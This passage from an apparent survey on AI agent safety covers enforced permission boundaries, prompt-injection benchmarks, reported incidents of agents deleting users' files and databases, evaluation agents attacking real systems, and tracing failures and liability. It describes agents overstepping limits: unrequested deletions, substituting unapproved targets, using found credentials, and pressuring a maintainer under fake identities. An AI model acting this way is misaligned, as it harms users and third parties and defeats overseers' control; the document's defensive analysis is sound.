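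Forbidding combinations of actions is also difficult in the shop, because the assistant's job includes reading a customer's record and then sending an outside email. Muruaga lets a declared task lift such a restriction before the session starts, but the restriction then no longer blocks an injected instruction to email Dana's record to a stranger. The shop would need another rule, such as one limiting recipients to the address on the order. The history of actions also resets each session, so an agent can read a secret in one session and send it in the next.

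### Permission for one exact action

Delegated permissions usually cover a type of action, but execution-time authorization covers one particular action just before it runs. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a product of this kind made by the author's company. The process has four steps:

1. Software rewrites the agent's request in a standard form, so that trivial differences such as the order of the fields disappear, and computes a hash of the result.
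2. It applies the policy to the action and the current state of the system, and permits the action, denies it or defers it to a person.
3. It records the decision and signs a permit tied to the hash, the policy's version and the state.
4. The program that runs the tool refuses any action without a matching permit.

A permit for the email telling Dana "Friday" therefore can't be used to send a different email, and it becomes invalid if the policy or the relevant state changes first. This addresses two faults that Santos-Grueiro found in released products, where an approval covered less than the action that ran or remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. In Fatmi's tests, a million duplicate requests never caused an action to run twice. This matters when a harness loses its connection and retries a payment. When the check timed out or an operator had switched it off, all 200 requests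 were denied or deferred.

The check is fast, with a median time of 2.2 milliseconds and 95 percent of decisions taking under 10 milliseconds. The evidence that it can't be bypassed is mixed. Direct calls to a tool without a permit failed in all 10,000 attempts, but Fatmi also reports 99.93 percent coverage in normal operation. By the paper's definition, this means that about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced.

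Muruaga's system requires a similar single-use token when a score combining an action's irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity exceeds a threshold. It rejected tokens that had expired, had already been used or belonged to a different action.

Neither system checks whether an approved action is a good idea, and Fatmi explicitly leaves that check out. If enough corrupt signers approve a false expense claim to meet the authority cut, the permit will match the payment. The same is true when an honest manager approves an invoice that turns out to be fake.

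### How far boundaries reduce exposure to injection

Enforced limits can reduce successful injections almost to zero for actions they forbid, even if the attacker controls everything the model outputs, but they do little about actions they allow. In Muruaga's InjecAgent results, the complete policy stopped every data theft but left 60.4 percent of the direct harm. Over the whole benchmark, 29.2 percent of the attacks still worked.

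Those figures assume a model that always follows the attacker's instructions. Strong current models rarely do, so adding a boundary will bring a smaller reduction in everyday use. But the boundary's protection doesn't depend on the model continuing to resist. Defences that try to recognise hostile text have no such guarantee. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite injections repeatedly, with only the success or failure of each attempt as feedback. The filter PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 percent of the rewritten ones succeeded. Of the five defences that had nearly eliminated the standard attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against the rewritten ones.

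A boundary can exclude more when the user describes the task precisely. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups: those that state the action and its details, those that state the action but leave the details to the material, and those that leave even the action to the material. Attacks succeeded much more often in the third group. For example, "pay this invoice" permits little beyond a payment, but "do what the invoice says" could permit almost anything. For the second request, a system can set a broad boundary, which protects less, or a narrow one, which often prevents the task from being done, as CaMeL's result on AgentDyn suggests.

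Limits on quantity help when the permitted actions have to include a risky one. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds of up to 50 dollars, an attacker who gets it to issue 200 refunds of that size will still take 10,000 dollars. A daily limit of 500 dollars would cap that day's loss at 500 dollars, however persuasive the attacker's text was. Muruaga's running limits work this way, and in one test a limit of two transfers blocked the third.

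### Fixed rules and model judgement

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, takes milliseconds, and no argument can change its refusal. But it can make the wrong decision if its categories are wrong. In Muruaga's tests on another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two tools for exporting data were labelled "write" instead of as sending data outside. The existing rules would have blocked both tools if they had been labelled correctly. A reviewer model might well have identified the purpose of a tool named "DataExportTool" from its name.

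Models are better than code at questions that depend on meaning, such as whether "clean up the PR" includes overwriting the project's history. But the attacks by Jha and colleagues show that a model can misjudge such questions when it is also reading an attacker's explanation of why the next step is necessary.

Most of these systems combine the two. In MasDrift a model writes the policy, in CaMeL a model writes the program, and code then enforces them. Using a model to write the rules saves work but introduces errors. According to Muruaga, Progent's developers report attack success rates of 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and 3.9 percent on the other benchmark with automatically generated policies, compared with zero on both with handwritten ones. *Agent-Sentry* avoids writing policies by learning limits from an agent's earlier successful runs, though these limits could presumably block a legitimate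 task that the agent has never done.

When a model has to help set the limits, it is safest if it does so before the system reads anything an outsider could have written. MasDrift's policy model meets this condition as long as the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The model that checks a call's scope doesn't, because the call's arguments may contain hostile text. But the verdict is the stricter of the scope level and the stage level, so fooling the scope model has a limited effect. If an attacker convinced it that a fraudulent payment belonged to the batch, the scope level would be 0, but the stage level would still be 1, and the system would ask the user before paying.

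## Incidents traced to the output that took effect

Users can switch off many of these limits. In July 2026, developers began reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, had deleted their files or databases. The deletions that OpenAI investigated happened most often in Codex sessions without a sandbox or reviewer, where little besides the model could stop a bad command.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions

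OpenAI released the model on 9 July. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory. By 15 July, two other developers, Bruno Lemos and Joey Kudish, had described losses of their own.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published what OpenAI had learned from "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Typically, the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without its sandbox or Auto-review. The model tried to change `$HOME`, which normally holds the path of the user's home directory, to define a temporary directory. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

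The statement doesn't explain how the model confused the two. One possibility looks like this:

```
export HOME=/tmp/scratch    # meant to last for the whole job
rm -rf "$HOME"              # deletes whatever HOME means at this moment
```

If both lines run in the same shell, the second deletes a temporary folder. If the harness starts a new shell for the second line, the first line's change to `HOME` is lost, and the second deletes the user's own files instead. A reviewer who saw only the second line couldn't tell which would happen.

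Without a sandbox, a shell command has no boundary to cross, so it doesn't trigger Auto-review. The agent's tool call was therefore the output that took effect.

A sandbox that allowed edits only in the project folder would have protected the rest of the home directory. Auto-review would probably have helped too. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux wrote that it rejects high-risk actions of this kind. In OpenAI's own tests, though, it missed about one overeager action in ten. Full access made the deletion possible, but the user hadn't asked for it, and Sottiaux also wrote that the model shouldn't behave this way even with full access.

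### What the users reported

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports Kudish's account that the model completed his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested. He said a subagent received an incorrect or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups.

Shumer's case also reportedly involved a subagent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was using Ultra, a high-autonomy mode, when a review subagent got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran a command that began deleting his home directory. He stopped it after it had removed most of his files. He acknowledged that he had turned on full access.

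If both accounts are right, a subagent's tool call was the output that took effect each time, but the errors arose in different places. In Kudish's session, the path was already wrong when the subagent received it, so the subagent may have followed the handoff exactly. In Shumer's session, the subagent made the mistake itself. A reviewing agent may not need to delete anything, and read-only access would have prevented the loss regardless of any error about `$HOME`. In a full-access Codex session, however, a reviewing subagent has full access too. Sottiaux's statement doesn't mention subagents, so their role in these cases rests on the users' accounts.

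Lemos lost the contents of a production database. In his screenshot, the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and they often empty a database first so that each run starts with the same data. The output that took effect was the command that started the tests. It may have looked routine, because the destructive instructions were in the tests. The tests' access to live data was a separate failure from the model's decision to run them.

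### The warning before release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the day before Shumer's loss, had warned of related behavior. In one evaluation, OpenAI put a user's changes and data in the workspace and measured whether the model could do its task without overwriting them. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of cases handled safely, failures rose from 12 to 17 percent. The smallest model in the family, Luna, scored 0.73.

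OpenAI had previously deployed models with extra prompting to prevent overwrites. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid them without that prompting, which may or may not explain the lower score. On a measure that also required completing the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

OpenAI also simulated how Sol would behave on its employees' coding work. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would neither expect nor accept, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI called the absolute rates low and advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long tasks. It attributed this behavior partly to the model's tendency to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed.

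In one internal case, a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might have been lost. No gate compared Sol's commands with the user's permission. A permit tied to the three names, like the ones in Fatmi's system, would not have matched the substitutes.

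The warning therefore described the right tendency but not the specific confusion over `$HOME`. It also left the choice of permission mode to the user.

### OpenAI's fixes

In July, Sottiaux said that OpenAI would update the developer message (standing instructions for the model), guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. The later changes are known mainly from secondary reports. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays reporting by The Decoder, Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI has closed a route by which full access could be switched on unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables and trained the model further against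 destructive behavior.

The instruction and the training should make bad requests rarer. If the model still makes one, the check on deletion targets can block it, so the model's tool call is no longer the last output that could stop such a deletion. The check might not have saved Lemos's database, because the command that starts a test suite isn't a deletion command. The fix to full access also matters for assigning responsibility, because it suggests that some users might have lost the sandbox without choosing to.

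Similar accidents have happened with another company's models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Claude mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. The same site's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic safety switch to Opus 4.8 preceded a second deletion and may have contributed to it. If so, the model that wrote the deletion command was not the one the developer had been using.

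The August changes may not have ended the problem at OpenAI either. In an unconfirmed report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user named lasertiger blames the newer GPT-6 Sol for damage costing more than $10,000.

### A prohibition that ran as a command

In a case that Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, describes, the destructive command came from OpenAI's own safety instructions. Codex was running on Windows with Git Bash, a program that executes shell commands. The deletion happened in four steps:

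1. Codex wrote a command with the path of a data file in the place where the shell expects a program.
2. The shell treated the file's contents as commands. The first record in the file contained the model's standing instructions.
3. Those instructions gave examples of prohibited commands, enclosed in backticks. To a person or a model, backticks mark a piece of code. To this shell, they mean that it should run the enclosed text.
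4. One example told the model never to delete the home directory. The shell ran the command in that example and deleted the directory.

By this account, no model requested the deletion. Codex's malformed tool call was the binding output because the shell executed whatever it received. The call triggered the deletion, but the deletion command itself came from the text of the prohibition. A reviewer could have discovered the danger only by inspecting the data file or observing the call's effects in a sandbox. The call also discarded error messages and ignored the code that signals failure, so the session continued with no obvious sign of trouble.

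A gate on file deletion could have helped if it acted on what the shell was about to do, not just on the command Codex had written. A more forcefully worded prohibition would not have helped.

### A token with too much authority

Earlier in 2026, an agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a post-mortem by the security company NeuralTrust. The agent encountered a credential error in staging, a separate environment for testing software. It should have reported the error, but it searched the code for a way to fix it. In a repository file, it found an access token for Railway, the hosting provider. Someone had created the token for managing domains, but it carried unrestricted authority.

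The agent's request to Railway was the last output on PocketOS's side that could have stopped the deletion. Railway could also have refused the request, but the token permitted the deletion. Limiting the token to domain management would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had still tried it. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data from internal disaster backups that the company doesn't advertise as part of its standard service.

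OpenAI's monitoring found the same behavior in Sol. A user asked it to keep a data pipeline running, and when a remote job couldn't read its files, Sol searched for cached credentials and copied them to the remote machine without authorization. In Dhuri's experiments, OpenCode used a more powerful token it found in a file. These cases come from different agents and settings, so they are hard to attribute to one faulty model. An agent trying to finish a task has a reason to use any credential it can reach, and a stored token often permits more than the task requires.

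### Security tests that reached real systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models exercises on simulated networks to test whether they can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it ran one of these exercises 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

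Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Assuming one model per run, these actions occurred in about one in five of the 43 Mythos runs and in one of the 35 Sol runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity, so they are much weaker evidence of a general rate than 19 separate incidents would be.

In the most serious case, a Mythos agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. No gate separated the agent from the internet, so its tool calls were enough to post the proposal and send the messages. The most dangerous part of the plan, getting the code into the project, depended on the maintainer, who was outside the test and refused.

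AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and contained the incident within about an hour. Its monitoring limited later actions but came too late to block the earlier ones. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, and because people were vigilant, not because a technical barrier stopped them.

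The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody had told them what they were prohibited from doing online, as Pinsent Masons notes in its account of AISI's technical report. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure. The sandbox held, but the agents could do more than anyone intended. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope, though agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

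One agent left messages on a public website offering to collaborate with other agents working on the exercise, and included instructions for reusing accounts it had created. AISI had run the agents separately, but later agents found and used what it had left.

In Anthropic's tests, the internet connection was an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, and Anthropic's September 2026 assessment added a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. The four cases involved different models:

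- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it realised they were real.
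- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Nothing inside the test after the agents' tool calls could have stopped these actions. The prompt included the statement "No internet access", but the network didn't enforce it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

More accurate instructions might have prevented some of the harm. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model proceeded much less often. Mythos 5's behavior changed little as the evidence that the network was real became clearer, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been due to chance.

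Anthropic also tested which of its current checks would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. The cybersecurity classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. This somewhat supports withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier, as auto mode does, although auto mode's classifier would also have missed one incident.

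In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, which is still far too often to rely on the model to respect a test environment's boundaries.

### A forged click

An attacker can also exploit a weakness in how software recognises the user's permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the security company Manifold Security demonstrated this in July 2026 with the browser extension Claude for Chrome. The extension waited for a user's click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but didn't verify that the click was genuine. Another installed extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar.

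The user had given Claude access to this material, and the click was supposed to show that the user wanted Claude to use it. When the extension accepted a forged click, Claude became a confused deputy, using its access on behalf of the other extension. Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, Claude didn't have to mistake hostile text for an instruction, because the extension had already accepted the request as the user's. A model better at resisting injections might therefore have made no difference.

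Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical when the user had chosen "Act without asking", because Claude then read the material silently. In that mode, Claude's tool call was the output that took effect. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible but didn't identify any victims.

### Comparison of the cases

| Case | Permission that existed | Output that took effect | Check absent or failed | Basis for the account |
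|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, home directories | Full access to the computer | The agent's or subagent's delete command | No sandbox or automatic review | OpenAI for the usual cause, users for the subagents' role |
| GPT-5.6, Lemos's database | Access to live data | The command that started the tests | Nothing kept the tests away from live data | The user |
| Codex on Windows | Ability to run shell commands | The malformed tool call | Nothing checked what the shell would execute | One blog |
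| PocketOS | A token for domains that also allowed deletion | The agent's request to the hosting provider | The token's scope was too broad | A security company's post-mortem |
| AISI, malicious code | Open internet access | The maintainer's refusal | The maintainer's check worked, but AISI had no live check | The testers |
| Anthropic's tests | An accidental internet connection | The agents' tool calls | Network isolation failed | The developer |
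| Claude for Chrome, acting without asking | Access to the user's accounts | Claude's tool call | The extension didn't verify the click | The security company that found the flaw |

In every row, the system could do something that nobody responsible for it had meant to permit, but the remedies differ. A sandbox would have protected most of Shumer's files, but it would not have limited what PocketOS's token could do on Railway's servers. Verifying clicks would fix the Chrome extension, but it would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

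### Limits of publicised cases

These cases don't show how often agents cause harm. People are more likely to publicise a lost database than a deletion that a gate blocked, so a collection of incidents will overrepresent cases where the gate was missing. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 deletions as extremely rare, but Sottiaux's statement didn't give the number of sessions needed to calculate a rate.

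Repeated coverage can also make a few incidents look like many. The AI Incident Database lists four reports about Shumer's loss. The OECD's AI-generated entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* describes incidents that "affected users globally", but its evidence is press coverage of a few developers' complaints.

The explanation became more definite as others repeated it. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions "most commonly" occurred with full access and no sandbox. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always", and Vaughan (2026) wrote in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported incident fitted the pattern.

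A deletion that happens while an agent is installed may not be caused by the model's output. A post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reports that a Mac user's documents disappeared although Codex was running in a sandbox with approval prompts. The session log contained no command that deleted them, and the Trash had changed five seconds before the app started its first conversation, so the user suspected the app's setup process rather than the agent.

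Official accounts of incidents can also change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that the company should not have inferred so much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

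## Finding out afterwards which output was responsible

To explain why Dana got the wrong delivery date, an investigator works backwards from the mail server's log to the tool call that sent the email, and then to any gate that let the call through. If the system kept a complete record, the investigator can simply look up the binding output. Establishing why the email contained the wrong date is harder, because the date may have passed through several agents first.

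### What a usable record holds

Suppose the shop's orchestrator looked up the order and handed the email to a mail agent. A usable record might look like this:

```
input     order record, read by orchestrator: "arrives Monday"
handoff   to mail agent: "Tell Dana her order arrives Friday"
request   send_email(to="dana@example.com", body="... Friday.")
verdict   allow (policy version 12: recipient is a known customer)
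run       send_email(to="dana@example.com", body="... Friday.")
effect    mail server accepted message 8841
answer    "I've emailed Dana about her delivery."
```

A log of final answers would contain only the last line, which is true and gives no sign of the error. The rest of the record shows that the orchestrator read "Monday" and wrote "Friday". The gate worked as designed, since its policy covered only the recipient. The shop could improve the orchestrator or have the gate compare the date with the order.

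The log needs separate lines for the request and the arguments actually used, because a program between the two can change a value, such as a payee's account number. It also needs the policy version, because an investigator who tested an old request against today's policy could wrongly conclude that the gate had malfunctioned.

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026), an opinion piece by an engineer at Capital One, would add the agent's identity and named owner, the permissions in force at the time and the origin of each input. Agents that share an account are hard to tell apart afterwards. Goli also mentions an OpenAI agent that accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Nobody notified the agency, Services Australia, until 10 September.

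Many logs leave out what each agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures whose logs contained only the agents' outputs. In at least 21 percent of them, a developer could not reliably work out the cause. The researchers then collected 220 failures with complete records. A model that could search those records identified the step responsible for the failure 30 percent of the time, but only 17 percent when it lacked the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

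A complete record can also show that the system had a chance to catch the error. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full. In 72 percent of them, the run contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it.

### Counterfactual replay

A transcript shows which outputs came before an effect, but not which of them made a difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about causes needs an experiment. In counterfactual replay, the investigator restores the system to its state just before one output, changes that output, reruns the steps that follow and checks whether the effect disappears. For Dana's email, the investigator would change "Friday" to "Monday"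 in the handoff. If "Monday" appears in the new emails, the handoff made the difference.

The gate's approval would pass the same test, because a refusal would also have kept the wrong date from reaching Dana. Replay can confirm that an output mattered, but it often confirms this for more than one output.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to test 13 models as investigators. Each model read 62 failed runs from a simulated online retailer and proposed one replacement action for each. The original agent then continued from that action on its own, five times. For comparison, the researchers also reran the same stretch five times with the agent's original action:

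```
effect = success rate with the replacement
       − success rate with the original action
```

In one run of 44 steps, the agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and confirm it by email. It failed because the email was missing or incomplete. The models disagreed about what to change:

| Change | Success with the change | Success with the original action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
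| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The first two changes are nine steps apart, and both appear to work. A benchmark that accepted only one correct step would have marked one of them wrong.

Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average effect, at 51.3 points, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them. The failed runs all came from small models in one simulated business.

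### Random variation, joint causes and changed surroundings

In the last row of the table, the original action succeeded in three of five reruns, although it had been part of a failed run. Language models can produce different outputs from the same input, so a failure can disappear by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7 percent succeeded. An investigator who didn't compare a change with unchanged reruns could credit a useless change with many such successes.

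Five reruns is also a very small sample. If the look-up at step 34 made no difference, all three successes among the ten reruns would still fall on the changed side by chance about once in 12 times. For the rewritten email, a split as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about once in 42 times.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures in three multi-agent frameworks and found that restarting the task from the beginning reproduced the original failure only 68.0 percent of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. They then built a replay system that feeds the agents the recorded results of every model and tool call up to a chosen point, and checks that each new request matches the old one. Replay raised the figure to 80.8 percent. The remaining variation came after the chosen point, where the agents ran live again.

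Changing one output at a time can also mislead when there are two mistakes. Suppose the order record and a delivery note both wrongly say Friday, and either alone would have put "Friday" in the email. Correcting one leaves the email wrong, so replay would suggest that neither mattered. By contrast, when an agent requests a bad refund and a reviewer model approves it, correcting either output prevents the refund. Canale and Soulis found five failures that no model could repair with a single change, and pointed out that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

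*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles combinations with Shapley values. This method from game theory averages what each correction adds across every possible order of making the corrections. In both examples above, each mistake would get half the credit. The equal shares don't show that the shop must correct both sources of the date but needs to correct only one output to stop the refund. The paper tests the method on synthetic examples with known causes.

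Replay also requires the investigator to restore everything outside the model to its state at the time of the original run. If the shop has since corrected Dana's order record, a rerun will read a different date. Luan and colleagues limit their guarantee to cases where someone has reset, isolated or restored the relevant external state. The rerun must not send Dana another email, so the investigator needs a simulated mail server, which may behave differently from the real one.

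A restored copy of a system's state can match the original byte for byte and still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from each one with a fixed program in place of a model. All the restored copies matched the originals exactly, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The copies lacked the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Saving that position as well made all 24 continuations match the original run.

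The restored copies all agreed, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend first rerunning a case with nothing changed and measuring how often it matches the original. In their test, the final outcomes were the same despite differences along the way, so it remains unclear how much such differences affect conclusions about real agents.

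### Automated failure attribution

Replay takes many reruns and a restorable environment. A less demanding option is to have a model read the log and name the responsible agent and step. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this, Who&When, in 2025. It contains the 184 failures that Chen and colleagues later examined, with human labels for the agent and step. Averaged over the original paper's settings, the best methods named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent.

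Newer models do better with similar methods. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods on Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods identified the right step in 30.4 to 36.4 percent of cases. Three of the five were the simple prompting methods from the 2025 paper, so much of the gain probably came from the model. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on a language model's internal activity instead of asking the model for an answer. The system beat the strongest competing method by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When.

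Failures in longer runs remain difficult to trace. LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and the decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end. The same five methods identified the right step in at most 13.2 percent of these runs. A new method, which compares suspicious steps with the handoffs that preceded them, identified the right step in 24.1 percent and the responsible role in 51.1 percent. The role result is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3 percent. Stronger models helped somewhat, and on a subset of 200 runs the new method identified the right step 30.0 percent of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 percent with Kimi K3.

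People also find it hard to identify which output was responsible. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same role 66.1 percent of the time and the same step 40.3 percent of the time. In more than a third of the pairs, the chosen steps were over 20 apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the labels became final, but a model marked wrong on a disputed run may still have given a defensible answer.

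Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. Suppose a subagent wrongly writes "Friday" and a second agent, whose job is to check dates, misses the error. LongRCA Bench would assign the failure to the subagent's step, where the error entered. Chen and colleagues would assign it to the checking agent's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. Their definition comes closer to identifying the binding output, while the LongRCA definition is more useful for finding where the content went wrong.

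High scores can also reflect how people chose the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on the data they tested. In their own collection of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the label marked the point where it stopped. On the failures with a confirmed step, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

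*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids uncertain labels by replaying the start of a successful run exactly, then inserting one error. This produced 12,326 failures whose origin is known, though an inserted error may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes a program that turns tool descriptions and company policies into rules that software can check, and logs the evidence for each violation. Microsoft reports that the program located failures 23.6 percent better than prompting alone.

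Current methods can suggest where an investigator should look first, but they name the right step less than a third of the time on long runs, so their answer alone is not enough to assign blame. A model may also be better at explaining failures than at preventing them. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it was given the whole failed run, but by 30.6 points when it monitored the same runs as they happened and could intervene once. The two scores did not differ significantly for the three other models tested both ways, so the gap may be specific to Sol.

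### Who answers for the output in law

Even a complete record and a careful replay don't determine who has to pay. The best-known case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

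Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and the customer suffered a loss by reasonably relying on what the chatbot said. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, so the case doesn't make every chatbot's promise enforceable. It was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

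DLA Piper (2026) reports that a German court also refused to treat a company's chatbot as a third party. The court prohibited the company from repeating the chatbot's false claims, but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States.

Contracts have their own rules. The 2000 US federal law on electronic signatures defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include current AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Under it, nobody can dismiss a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law leaves courts to decide when that is so. If the shop's assistant orders 500 boxes instead of 50, the shop can't escape the order just because no person reviewed it, but it could still dispute whether the assistant's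 action was legally attributable to the shop.

Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues for treating an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company would be bound by what its AI signs, as it is by what an employee signs. Baker McKenzie also expects accountability generally to fall on companies and their people, and cites a recent California law that bars defendants from asserting that AI caused the harm. The company that supplies the AI may also be liable. PYMNTS describes a case in which a court let discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool had acted as the employers' agent.

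The clearest dispute over an agent's actions is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an AI shopping agent that used Amazon's site on behalf of customers. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Patel, a lawyer at FBT Gibbons, the court held that a customer's permission did not override Amazon's express ban, so the agent's access may have broken federal hacking law. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. In *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, Vaughn (2026) interprets the appeals court's ruling as making users liable for what their agents do. That interpretation seems too strong, because the ruling was preliminary, concerned access to computers, and did not settle who pays when an agent causes a loss.

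### Why the answers can differ

In Moffatt's case, the chatbot's reply led to the purchase. The reply described a refund that Air Canada's policy did not permit, and the airline's staff refused to pay it. The chatbot had neither the technical means nor the authority to grant a refund, but Air Canada still had to pay because its legal liability depended on whether it had taken reasonable care over what it told a customer.

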